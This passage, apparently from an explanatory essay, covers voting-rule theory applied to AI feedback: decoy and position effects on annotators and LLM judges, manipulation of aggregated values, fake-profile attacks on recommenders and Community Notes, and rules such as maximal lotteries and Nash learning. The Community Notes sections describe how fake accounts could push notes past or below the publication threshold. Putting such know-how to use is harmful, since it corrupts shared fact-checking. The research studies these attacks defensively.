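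Comparing all the pairs made a bigger difference than changing the bracket. On a task about legal chess moves, GPT-5.2 produced at least one correct answer to 80 per cent of the problems. The knockout chose a correct answer to 70 per cent of them, and random brackets ranged from 68.7 to 71.3 per cent. Choosing the answer with the most wins against all seven rivals raised the score to 75.7 per cent. The verifiers preferred the correct answer in 87.9 per cent of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If the matches were independent, a single correct answer would win all three knockout rounds only about 68 per cent of the time, wherever it started in the bracket. In a full tournament, it could lose a match and still finish first.

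The random brackets understate what a deliberate choice could achieve, because lucky draws on some problems cancel out unlucky draws on others. Someone who could predict the verdicts could choose a different bracket for each problem. Drawing the bracket at random once the solutions are fixed prevents this and takes almost no effort.

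## Framing: when the presentation of options changes the votes

*Framing* changes the pairwise votes themselves, whereas adding a clone or choosing which pairs to compare changes only how a rule combines them. After green joins the list in the five-voter example, three voters still prefer blue to red, and a rule that elects the Condorcet winner still picks blue. But suppose a developer formats red's text more neatly, and one of blue's supporters now ranks red first. Red then beats blue by three votes to two and wins under the Borda count, plurality and any rule that elects the Condorcet winner.

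No voting rule can correct this by itself, because a rule works only from the ballots. Three votes for red could come from three people with a settled preference for it, or from two such people and one who liked how it was formatted. The ballots are the same in both cases, so the rule gives the same result. A developer who wants to remove the effect has to collect the votes differently, or record how each option appeared and adjust for it.

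### The attraction effect

One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. When people choose between two options, the *target* and the *competitor*, a *decoy* is a third option that the target dominates but the competitor does not. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed that adding a decoy can make people more likely to choose the target, which is called the *attraction effect*. Most models of choice rule this out, because they imply that adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one.

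One of their examples uses six-packs of beer, with quality ratings from a blind taste test.

| Beer | Price | Quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $2.20 | 40 |

The decoy costs more and tastes worse than the target, but it is cheaper than the competitor. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues, 153 business students chose from two or three options in each of six product categories. Only about 2 per cent of choices went to a decoy, yet adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent. When 93 of the students repeated the task two weeks later without the decoys, the target's share differed by only 3 points, which Huber and colleagues attributed to students repeating their earlier answers.

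*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that one person could produce this effect by adding up ranks across attributes, as a Borda count does across voters. On price, the beers rank target, decoy, competitor. On quality, they rank competitor, target, decoy. These are the two rankings from the five-voter example, with attributes in place of voters. If a buyer gives price 40 per cent of the weight and quality 60, the competitor wins without the decoy, but the target leads by 1.4 to 1.2 with it. If an annotator chooses this way, the decoy can change their vote before the developer aggregates any votes.

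Adding up ranks probably doesn't explain the whole effect. If both attributes matter equally, it predicts that a decoy with the target's price but lower quality helps the target as much as one that has the same quality but costs more. Huber and colleagues found that decoys of the first kind, which were worse only on the target's weaker attribute, raised its share by 13 points, while those of the second kind raised it by 4.

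A decoy can help the target in two ways. It may sway the voters who see it, and under the Borda count it also acts as an inferior clone. Deleting the decoy from the data before training undoes only the second effect. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) discusses a "phantom" version of the attraction effect, in which people can see the decoy but cannot choose it.

The attraction effect requires annotators to see the target, the competitor and the decoy together. An annotator who sees only the target and the competitor can be influenced by the decoy only if they remember it from an earlier pair. The risk is greater when annotators rank several responses together, as they did in OpenAI's 2022 procedure. Splitting those rankings into pairs afterwards does not undo the influence of seeing the responses side by side.

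The size of the decoy effect on annotators is uncertain. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found no decoy effect when people chose between lotteries with three possible prizes, perhaps because it was hard to spot that one lottery dominated another. It also cites three studies that found no effect in realistic choices where the options, like chatbot responses, were not described numerically.

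### First or second in a pair

Pairwise comparisons exclude decoys, but one option still has to come first, and the order can affect the choice. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason for their choice.

AI judges can be even more sensitive to the order of options. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 to compare summaries, then swapped the order and asked again. The largest model chose the same position both times in 18 per cent of cases, and the smallest did so in 56 per cent.

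In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 later models as shopping agents in more than 80,000 trials. Each agent opened two product pages and put one product in the basket. In some trials the researchers added a *nudge* to one page, such as a line calling the product a best seller. They also gave 30 people the same choices, with the products' original prices and ratings.

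| Chooser | Effect of being seen first | Effect of a nudge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 points | +0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +37.2 |
| People | +4.0 | +9.9 |

The 4-point effect for people and the −9.2-point effect for Claude Sonnet 4 could both easily be chance. When the researchers made prices and ratings equal, order and nudges had a larger effect on most of the agents. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product grew from 2 points to 47. Presentation has the most influence when the options are hard to tell apart on other grounds, as they often are near the top of a leaderboard.

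*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested the extreme case by offering twelve models two identical investments labelled A and B. Seven models gave one label a probability of about 99 per cent or more. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But it would be harmful in a vote that counts two near-identical responses as separate alternatives, because the one in the favoured position would win almost every time.

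A developer can cancel the average effect of position by showing every pair in both orders, but this does not recover the information lost when the judge decides by position. Suppose a judge would prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time on merit, but decides by position alone in 56 per cent of cases. Across both orders, A wins 59 per cent of the time. If the judge always decides by position, every pair ties, as it would if the judge had no preference.

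### Adding a third option for an AI judge

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether adding a worse third option changes how models compare the other two. Each model chose between investments described by expected return and risk, and answered with a single letter. The added investment had a lower return and higher risk than both others, so it gave no reason to favour either. The researchers averaged over option positions to remove order effects.

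Buchanan and Foster scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the odds between the original two options stayed the same, as Luce's condition requires. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a 17 per cent change in the odds, to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15. In their results, 11 of the 12 models did even worse at treating identical options alike, although Buchanan and Foster call Luce's condition the weakest of the six consistency conditions they tested.

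When one investment dominated another, the models nearly always preferred it, and their rankings rarely formed cycles. According to Buchanan and Foster, the added option mostly changed the strength of a preference, not its direction. That is a bigger problem for a reward model, which learns from how often each option wins, than for a rule that uses only the direction of each preference. All the models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to judges that do.

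In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger test on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls, in which Jev sorted customer messages and news items by topic. For each text, they first offered only the correct label and the most plausible wrong one, then added a third label.

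Every kind of added label changed the odds between the original two labels by more than they normally varied between repeated calls. Even an unrelated topic, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, typically shifted the odds enough to turn an even chance into about 55 per cent. A paraphrase of the wrong label had the largest effect, typically enough to turn an even chance into 61 to 63 per cent. With 255 options, the typical shift would turn an even chance into about 73 per cent.

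A label similar to the wrong answer took support from that answer and so helped the correct one, which is the opposite of the attraction effect. This is only indirect evidence about decoys, because a similar label is not necessarily a dominated one and these tasks had right answers. Adding one label also did little practical damage, since Jev's overall accuracy hardly changed.

Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the dependence on the list. It also made Jev choose the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Judging each option alone therefore protects against framing by the other options but removes comparisons that help the model choose correctly.

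### Evidence from human annotators

There is less evidence on people who label data for AI systems, and most of it concerns order. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that its annotators' choices differed by only 5.1 per cent between the two positions, which it contrasts with 25 to 75 per cent for early AI judges. *The crowd is made of people* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) reports that workers who rated results for Microsoft's Bing search engine were biased towards the left side of the screen and were affected by fatigue and by earlier items. Neither study tested whether a decoy changes how annotators rank chatbot responses.

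Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly annotators hold their preferences. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses. In a fifth of the trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants detected only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant rejected a response that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

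The experiment shows that asking annotators to justify their choices is a poor way to find out whether those choices reflect a stable preference. It does not show that presentation changes votes, because the swap came after the vote. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40 per cent showed some sign of awareness.

Standard checks on a reward model may not reveal the problem either. When Wu reversed a random 10 per cent of the labels in a training set, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs whose responses were closest in score did far more damage than reversing them on the 30 per cent whose responses were furthest apart. Presentation is also most likely to decide the vote when the responses are close.

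### Who writes the options and the question

Framing becomes strategic when someone chooses a presentation to influence the result. In a shop, the seller writes the product description and can charge more if it attracts buyers. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this reward. They gave an AI shopper two equivalent products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. Six of the added sentences won at least 95 per cent of choices at equal prices, but the price increases needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. Sentences with win rates near 100 per cent can therefore differ greatly in influence.

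The companies that enter models on a leaderboard have a similar incentive to adjust the style of the answers.

An agent's instructions can influence its choices more than the wording of the options does. In the shopping experiments, telling the agent that its user distrusts expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the nudges, while telling it that the user values such recommendations highly made it follow the nudges almost every time. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models chose the premium version of a product 36 per cent more often when the money came from a gift card instead of a current account, although the money is worth the same.

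Instructions also affect human annotators. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed the wording of the question participants answered when comparing an AI system's behaviour, and their preferences moved towards the pattern the researchers had chosen. The aim was benign, since training works better when people judge behaviour the way the algorithm assumes. A developer could use the same technique to obtain the preferences it wants and then present them as the public's. If an AI judge applying written principles replaces the human annotators, whoever writes the principles has this power.

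### Changing who counts and what they value

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, treats framing as one form of manipulation. For AI systems designed to follow a society's combined values, Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes those values in the actor's favour. Someone can change whose values count, how the system measures each person's values, or how it combines them. Loaded questions and restricted answer choices affect how values are measured.

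Changing whose votes count differs from framing because every remaining vote can be sincere and unaffected by presentation. If a designer excludes two of blue's three supporters, red beats blue by two votes to one. Adding voters can also change the result. Baum notes that if AI systems counted as members of society, someone could mass-produce supporters by copying software.

People outside the design team can also change the values a system finds. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive, and a second country kills the first country's population so that the system will follow the second country's values. Under a rule that counts only the living, this result is not an error. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging manipulation, and that deriving it from the combined values would be circular.

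One objection is that somebody has to choose the separate standard, and could pick one that gives the result they want. Baum accepts that designers can manipulate any ethical framework, and suggests a hybrid in which society's values guide the system only within limits set by another theory. This would rule out some of the worst outcomes, but the designers would still choose the limits.

Baum also wrote that few AI systems of this kind existed outside research, and recommended monitoring the technology and acting when necessary. That recommendation seems too relaxed if systems trained with ordinary reward models count, because developers already decide whom to ask and what to ask them.

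### Influence and persuasion

Influence that changes votes can be legitimate. Baum's definition of manipulation includes teaching ethics and making honest arguments, which Baum regards as good because people develop their moral views through open debate. It is difficult to distinguish these from influence that gives voters no reason to change their minds.

Buecheler and colleagues distinguish messages that add information from those that only rephrase it. A shopper who reads that a product was "chosen by over 10,000 customers" learns something relevant if the claim is true and is deceived if it is false. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so if the choice depends on which sentence appears, the presentation must be the cause. In their tests, this change of wording had a larger effect, measured as an equivalent change in price, than most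 of the other cues.

Chatbot responses are harder to divide in this way. Headings and bullet points may add no information but still make an answer easier to use, and an annotator who rewards them may be judging quality correctly. A developer can measure the effect by showing the same content in different formats to different annotators. Suppose red beats blue 60 per cent of the time with bullet points and 40 per cent without. The developer then knows that formatting decides the result, but not which figure to give the voting rule, because every response has to appear in some format. Averaging the two figures gives a tie, while using only the finished product's format gives a winner.

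## Recommender systems: fake profiles, copied items and strategic users

A recommender system turns many people's ratings, purchases and clicks into a ranking of items. Unlike an election, it produces a separate ranking for each user, in addition to the differences discussed in the first section, which were unreliable clicks and a catalogue controlled by suppliers. Many systems use *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what a user will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes, so each user's ranking is in effect the result of an election in which the people most like them have the most votes.

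### Why third items matter

Suppose Ana has heard neither song X nor song Y. Ben gave X five stars and Y three, while Cara gave X two and Y five. A simple recommender predicts Ana's ratings by averaging Ben's and Cara's, weighting each person by the number of songs they and Ana rated alike. Ben agrees with Ana only on song Z and Cara only on song W, so their ratings count equally.

| Situation | Predicted rating of X | Predicted rating of Y |
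|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Cara changes her rating of W and no longer agrees with Ana | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Someone adds a fake user who agrees with Ana on Z and W, and gives X five stars and Y one | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| The catalogue lists Z three times, and Ana and Ben rate every copy alike | 4.25 | 3.5 |

In the second row, nobody has changed their opinion of X or Y, but the system now recommends X. The system therefore violates Arrow's condition, the version of IIA that compares two profiles. Collaborative filtering is supposed to work this way, because Cara's rating of W is evidence about whether she shares Ana's taste.

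In 2000, David Pennock, Eric Horvitz and Lee Giles studied recommenders that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, accept any combination of ratings, follow unanimous preferences, and ignore differences in how harshly or generously people use the rating scale. They showed that with at least three items, such a recommender's predictions for a user must always follow the strict preferences of one particular person.

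This is Arrow's dictator in a recommender system. It sounds less alarming here because Ana might gladly take advice from someone who shares her taste in music. But the condition also prevents the system from finding that person by comparing ratings of other songs. It would have to choose someone in advance, regardless of the ratings.

A system could instead take its weights from outside the ratings, for example from a network showing which people each user trusts. *Trust-based recommendation systems* (2008) proposes five axioms for such systems and proves that no system can satisfy all of them.

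### Fake profiles

The third row of the table shows a *fake-profile attack*, also called *shilling*. The attacker adds fake voters instead of misreporting a real voter's preferences, so strategyproof rules do not protect against it. For example, if one of 100 ballots is drawn at random to decide the outcome, nobody has a reason to lie, but a voter who adds ten fake voters raises their chance of getting their own way from 1 to 10 per cent.

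Fake profiles can be especially effective in collaborative filtering because a profile's influence depends on which users it resembles. The fake user in the table agrees with Ana on two songs, so it has as much weight as Ben and Cara combined. Attackers may use fake profiles to promote an item or hurt a competing one. Much of the research on these attacks dates from the 2000s, but a recent study used data from a large system that adapts collaborative filtering to fact-checking.

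### Community Notes and agreement across camps

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system, Community Notes, is meant to publish a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses the same core method.

The algorithm scores the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and models rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

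$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings and $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation, so their product is high when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness score, which must exceed 0.40 for the note to be published. Community Notes estimates the product to keep its effect out of that score, whereas in a film recommender it would be the most useful term, because it captures personal taste.

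Suppose 90 raters at position −0.5 all call a note helpful and 10 raters at +0.5 all call it unhelpful. A straight line through these ratings has a height of 0.5 at the centre of the scale. If 70 per cent of each camp call a second note helpful, its line has a height of 0.7 there. Apart from some adjustments, that height determines a note's score, so the second note scores higher even though only 70 raters, rather than 90, called it helpful. This makes it hard for a large faction to win by numbers alone.

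But the algorithm infers each rater's position from how they rated other notes. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied whether one person could exploit this with accounts that appear to hold opposing views. They worked offline with X's public data of 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings. In a simulation, 100 controlled accounts covered positions from −0.4 to 0.4.

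They then estimated how many notes less than two weeks old would cross the publication threshold with fewer than ten added ratings.

| Original helpfulness score | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

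The paper's headline figure of 10.7 per cent assumes a wider range of positions than the simulated accounts reached, while the 7.0 per cent figure matches what they achieved. Many of the other vulnerable notes were already close to the threshold, where a small change in score matters less because a note that scores 0.39 is hardly worse than one that scores 0.41.

The analysis also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. This can happen when the note's existing raters are all on one side and like it, and someone further out on the same side then rates it "not helpful". The algorithm responds by fitting a steeper line, which is higher at the centre of the scale and so gives the note a higher score. The Borda count can't fail in this way, because ranking an option lower never adds to its points.

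Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for maintaining ten accounts. This estimate covers only the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together and checks whether a note's score depends on its most active raters, which makes the accounts harder to reuse. A published note also attracts new ratings from real users, who may vote it down again.

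X now also recalculates each score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. An attacker who controls ten accounts can choose which notes to rate, but not which notes X asks them about. If X asked a random 1 per cent of raters about each note, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. This defence is promising against fake profiles in general, though the hundredfold increase comes from a cost model, not from observed attacks. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, X's parent company.

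### Suppressing notes

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the opposite attack, in which raters vote down notes they know are helpful. They ran X's published code on simulated data, with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters whose true views the researchers had set.

When about 20 per cent of raters targeted the helpful notes of one political side, the algorithm published none of those notes and treated the other side's notes much as before. As few as 5 per cent could be enough when the honest raters were polarised or rated mostly notes from one side. When the dishonest raters instead voted down helpful notes from both sides, about 12 per cent could block every helpful note, even without coordination. The algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions, but above that level the dishonest raters had changed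 the decisions themselves, so it no longer removed them.

X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, so a 5 per cent share would be nearly 58,000 people. The two studies therefore describe different threats. A few accounts may be able to move a single borderline note, but silencing one side altogether would take a large faction, which might consist of real people voting insincerely.

In the simulations, missing votes also kept many helpful notes from being published. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3 per cent of the helpful ones unpublished. With ratings as sparse as on X, it left 30 to 40 per cent unpublished in the most favourable realistic set-up, and more than 80 per cent when raters differed greatly in generosity. The exact rates depend on how Truong and colleagues simulated the raters, but manipulation is clearly easier when each note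 has few ratings.

### Copied and mass-produced items

Suppliers can add copies of items instead of fake users. In the last row of the first table, the catalogue lists Z three times. Ana and Ben's agreement on that one song counts three times, so Ben's opinion outweighs Cara's and the system recommends X. All the ratings are sincere and neither X nor Y is copied, but the copies of Z change whose taste appears to match Ana's. This goes beyond the Borda count's failure of independence of clones, where copies add opponents but don't change the voters' weights.

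Copies also give a supplier more chances to benefit from luck. Suppose half of all listeners like a song, and a platform promotes any new song that at least nine of its first ten listeners like. A single upload has about a 1 per cent chance of promotion. If the supplier uploads the song 100 times under different titles, the chance that at least one copy is promoted rises to about 66 per cent. Uploading copies resembles strategic candidacy on leaderboards, but a recommender's catalogue is much larger, and most new items have few ratings.

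A supplier with many similar songs doesn't need first place, because a recommender typically shows several items at once. Ten similar songs can fill a list of ten, even if the listener would have been happy with one of them and nine different songs. As in reward-model training, near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact copies. Here they include remixes, cover versions and large sets of songs generated from nearly the same instructions. Waiting for more ratings before promoting a song reduces the role of luck, but it also delays good new songs.

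### Dividing donated food by Borda count

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a Pittsburgh project that openly used the Borda count to make recommendations. The project worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to decide which organisation should receive each donation.

Staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations took part, and the researchers built 23 models of their views. Most participants trained their models by choosing between pairs of hypothetical recipients, while some preferred to write an explicit scoring rule. For each donation, every model ranks the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member then chooses from the top twelve.

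On average, participants gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The staff group had only three members, so each staff member's model had about 15 per cent of the votes, compared with 3 per cent for each recipient organisation's model.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 past donations.

| Measure | Human staff | WeBuildAI |
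|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without making journeys longer. The test did not compare the Borda count with another voting rule, so the improvement may come mostly from the participants' models.

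The team chose the Borda count partly because it copes well with prediction errors. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) assumed that each model's ranking is a randomly distorted version of the person's true ranking. They proved that if one option's true average Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that these errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. This guarantee does not hold for rules that always follow the majority ranking when the pairwise majorities contain no cycle. In some cases, these rules are likely to reverse a pair even though the true margins are large.

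This is an advantage for a system that predicts votes, but it mostly doesn't apply to manipulation, because the proof assumes that voters' errors are random and independent. When people misreport to help the same option, their errors all favor that option and don't cancel out.

Lee and colleagues argue that it is "virtually impossible" for participants to benefit from strategic behaviour, because one model votes on many unpredictable future donations. This argument is persuasive for a person who wants to win a particular donation, but less so for someone with a lasting interest. The manager of a large food pantry could train a model to favour large organisations every time. Participants honestly disagreed about whether size should count for or against a recipient, so the exaggeration would not stand out. With 3 per cent of the votes, one manager would have little effect, but several with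 the same interest could have more. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the question still needs real-world testing.

An organisation could also try to change the list of alternatives by registering two branches as separate recipients. Most models would then rank the branches close together, and both might appear among the top twelve. The charity can check for this more easily than a music platform, because it had only 380 eligible organisations and works with them directly.

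### Users who train their recommender

Ordinary users also have a reason to behave strategically, because their clicks affect what they are recommended later. Someone might skip a song they enjoy to keep similar songs from dominating their recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people in two five-minute listening sessions.

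The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, so only the instructions differed. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

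People who thought likes mattered most liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants who expected personal recommendations used the like and dislike buttons 3.6 more times than those who did not, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some immediate enjoyment to teach the system more about their taste.

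Participants who expected recommendations also used the player's other controls more, even though the instructions never mentioned those controls. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but that can't easily explain this difference. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they behave strategically on real platforms. Some ignore things they like, browse in private mode or keep separate accounts for different moods.

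The experiment is good evidence that people respond to what they believe about an algorithm, but most of the behaviour it measured, such as pressing "like" more often when likes count, was closer to expressing preferences clearly than to lying. The incentives also differ from those in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, where voters compete over one shared result. A listener and a music service share the goal of finding songs that suit the listener, who misleads the service only because it interprets honest behaviour crudely.

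The harm can still spread to others. In a 2023 theoretical study by Andreas Haupt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Chara Podimata, cited by Cen and colleagues, users exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, and minorities are particularly affected. Suppose Ana mainly likes jazz but also enjoys a current hit. If playing the hit would make the service treat her as a mainstream pop listener, she has a reason to skip it. If she does, the service treats this as evidence that jazz fans dislike the hit and stops recommending it to others who would have enjoyed it.

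## Rules that resist clones and misreporting, and what they cost

Some voting rules stop near-duplicate options from changing the winner, and others give voters no reason to lie, but each lacks some other property that people want in a voting rule.

### Maximal lotteries

A *maximal lottery* comes from a game in which two players each secretly name a colour. A player's score is the *margin*, meaning the number of voters who prefer that player's colour minus the number who prefer the other. For the five voters, the first player's scores are as follows.

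| First player names | Second player names red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | +5 | −1 |
| Green | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Blue | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Blue never loses, so both players should always name it. If the majorities form a cycle, every colour loses to another, and the best a player can do is choose at random, using the probabilities given by the maximal lottery. No other lottery beats it on average, so when both players use it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. A maximal lottery always exists, and a computer can find it quickly from the margins.

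A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 100 per cent, so blue wins outright. Cloning red makes no difference, because every clone loses to blue by three votes to two. More generally, removing an option with no chance of winning leaves the lottery unbeaten, because fewer options remain that could beat it.

When three options form a cycle, each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the counterexample from Procaccia and colleagues, A beats B by 64 to 36, B beats C by 64 to 36, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The margins are 28, 28 and 10, so A and C each have about a 42 per cent chance and B has about 15 per cent. If C is duplicated, the two copies share C's 42 per cent and the chances of A and B stay the same, whereas under the Borda count the duplication moved B ahead of A.

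Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig proved in 2016 that, given some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that meets two consistency requirements. The first is that if two separate groups of voters each choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too. The second is that a set of clones must get the same total chance as a single option, divided according to how voters rank the clones. No rule that avoids chance can meet both requirements. Maura-Rivero and colleagues connect the clone requirement to the "dog", "cat" and "feline" example, where it means that adding "feline" can take probability from "cat" but not from "dog".

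They also describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions, citing a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt. That theorem concerns how a group compares lotteries, and it restricts the preferences voters may have over them. It does not guarantee that the odds between two options stay fixed when voters move a third. In the three-voter cycle, red, blue and green each have a one-third chance of winning. If all three voters move green to last place, red wins outright, although nobody has changed how they rank red against blue.

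### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, has language models play this kind of game. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and the response people are more likely to prefer wins. The goal of training is to find a model that no opponent beats on average.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery. If a share $p$ of people prefer response $a$ to response $b$, counting anyone indifferent as half, then $a$'s win rate is $p$ and its margin per voter is $2p - 1$. A strategy that maximises the win rate therefore also maximises the margin. The proof assumes that indifferent people choose at random, so a habit of picking the first response would distort the result unless the developer varied the order. In practice developers only approximate a maximal lottery, because they estimate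 win rates from limited data and usually keep the model close to its starting point.

One method of this kind, *self-play preference optimisation*, has the model write several responses and rewards each one for the share of the others it would beat. This is an average win rate, as in the Borda count, but the opponents are the model's own current responses. Suppose the model starts by writing each colour a third of the time. If a match between identical colours counts as half a win, red wins 63 per cent of its matches and blue 57. Green does worst, so training makes it rarer. Once green falls below a fifth of the responses, blue has a higher win rate than red, and training favours blue until the model writes only blue.

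Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by asking it to name its favourite colour. They simulated three populations: the five voters, the same voters choosing only between red and blue, and the three-voter cycle. For each population they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colours and a voter at random.

| Simulated population | Model trained by RLHF | Model trained by self-play |
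|---|---|---|
| Five voters, three colours | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| Five voters, red and blue only | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Three-voter cycle | One colour nearly always (green in this run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

These results match the theory, but the experiment's setup gave self-play an advantage. RLHF had to train a reward model on the comparisons, while self-play received win rates calculated directly from the data. This was easy with only three colours, but a chatbot can write too many different texts for people to compare every pair. A real system would need a second model to predict the missing win rates, and the experiment did not test whether those predictions would be good enough.

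### What a maximal lottery gives up

If majorities form a cycle, people who ask the same question get different answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this appropriate, since no answer is more justified than the others. It is less appropriate when an organisation needs a single policy. If there is no cycle, the lottery always selects the answer that the majority prefers. When 51 per cent of people prefer blue to red, the model always answers blue, and the other 49 per cent never get what they want.

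A maximal lottery also does not score individual responses, so developers could not use it to discard those below a certain quality. With 1,000 responses, a reward model produces 1,000 scores, but the lottery depends on 499,500 pairwise win rates. A leaderboard based on the lottery would give the Condorcet winner 100 per cent and every other model zero.

The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose red's two supporters value red at 1 and blue at 0, while blue's three supporters value blue at 1 and red at 0.9. Red is worth 4.7 in total and blue 3. The Borda count picks red, but the maximal lottery picks blue. Borda is still not safer in general, since Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can lose far more average utility than Nash learning in the worst case.

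Another objection is that probably no single text beats every other possible text. Maura-Rivero and colleagues answer that there is always a *Smith set*, the smallest group of options that each beat everything outside the group. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, the set might contain many good summaries, and the lottery would choose among them. This works if the set is small. But McKelvey's result implies that when responses differ in several ways, the majority cycles can include almost every response, and belonging to the Smith set then guarantees very little.

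### The Schulze method

The Schulze method elects a Condorcet winner when there is one and resolves most cycles without using chance. It compares options using chains of head-to-head victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. One option ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back.

In the example from Procaccia and colleagues, C beats A directly with 55 per cent. But A beats B and B beats C with 64 per cent each, so the chain from A through B to C has strength 64, and the full ranking is A, B, C. A duplicate of C wins and loses against A and B by the same amounts as the original, so it creates no stronger chain between A and B, and their order stays the same. For the five voters, the method ranks blue first, red second and green last, with or without further clones of red.

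The Schulze method suits leaderboards better than a maximal lottery does because it returns a ranking. *Soft condorcet optimization for ranking of general agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) proposes another option, which looks for the ranking of AI agents that contradicts the fewest comparisons. The five voters make 15 comparisons. The order blue, red, green contradicts four of them and the Borda order contradicts five, so an exact version of this method would put blue first.

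The Schulze method can still produce a tie when all the majorities in a cycle are the same size, and it ignores how strongly voters prefer one option to another. It is also harder to explain to voters than adding up points.

### The Habermas Machine

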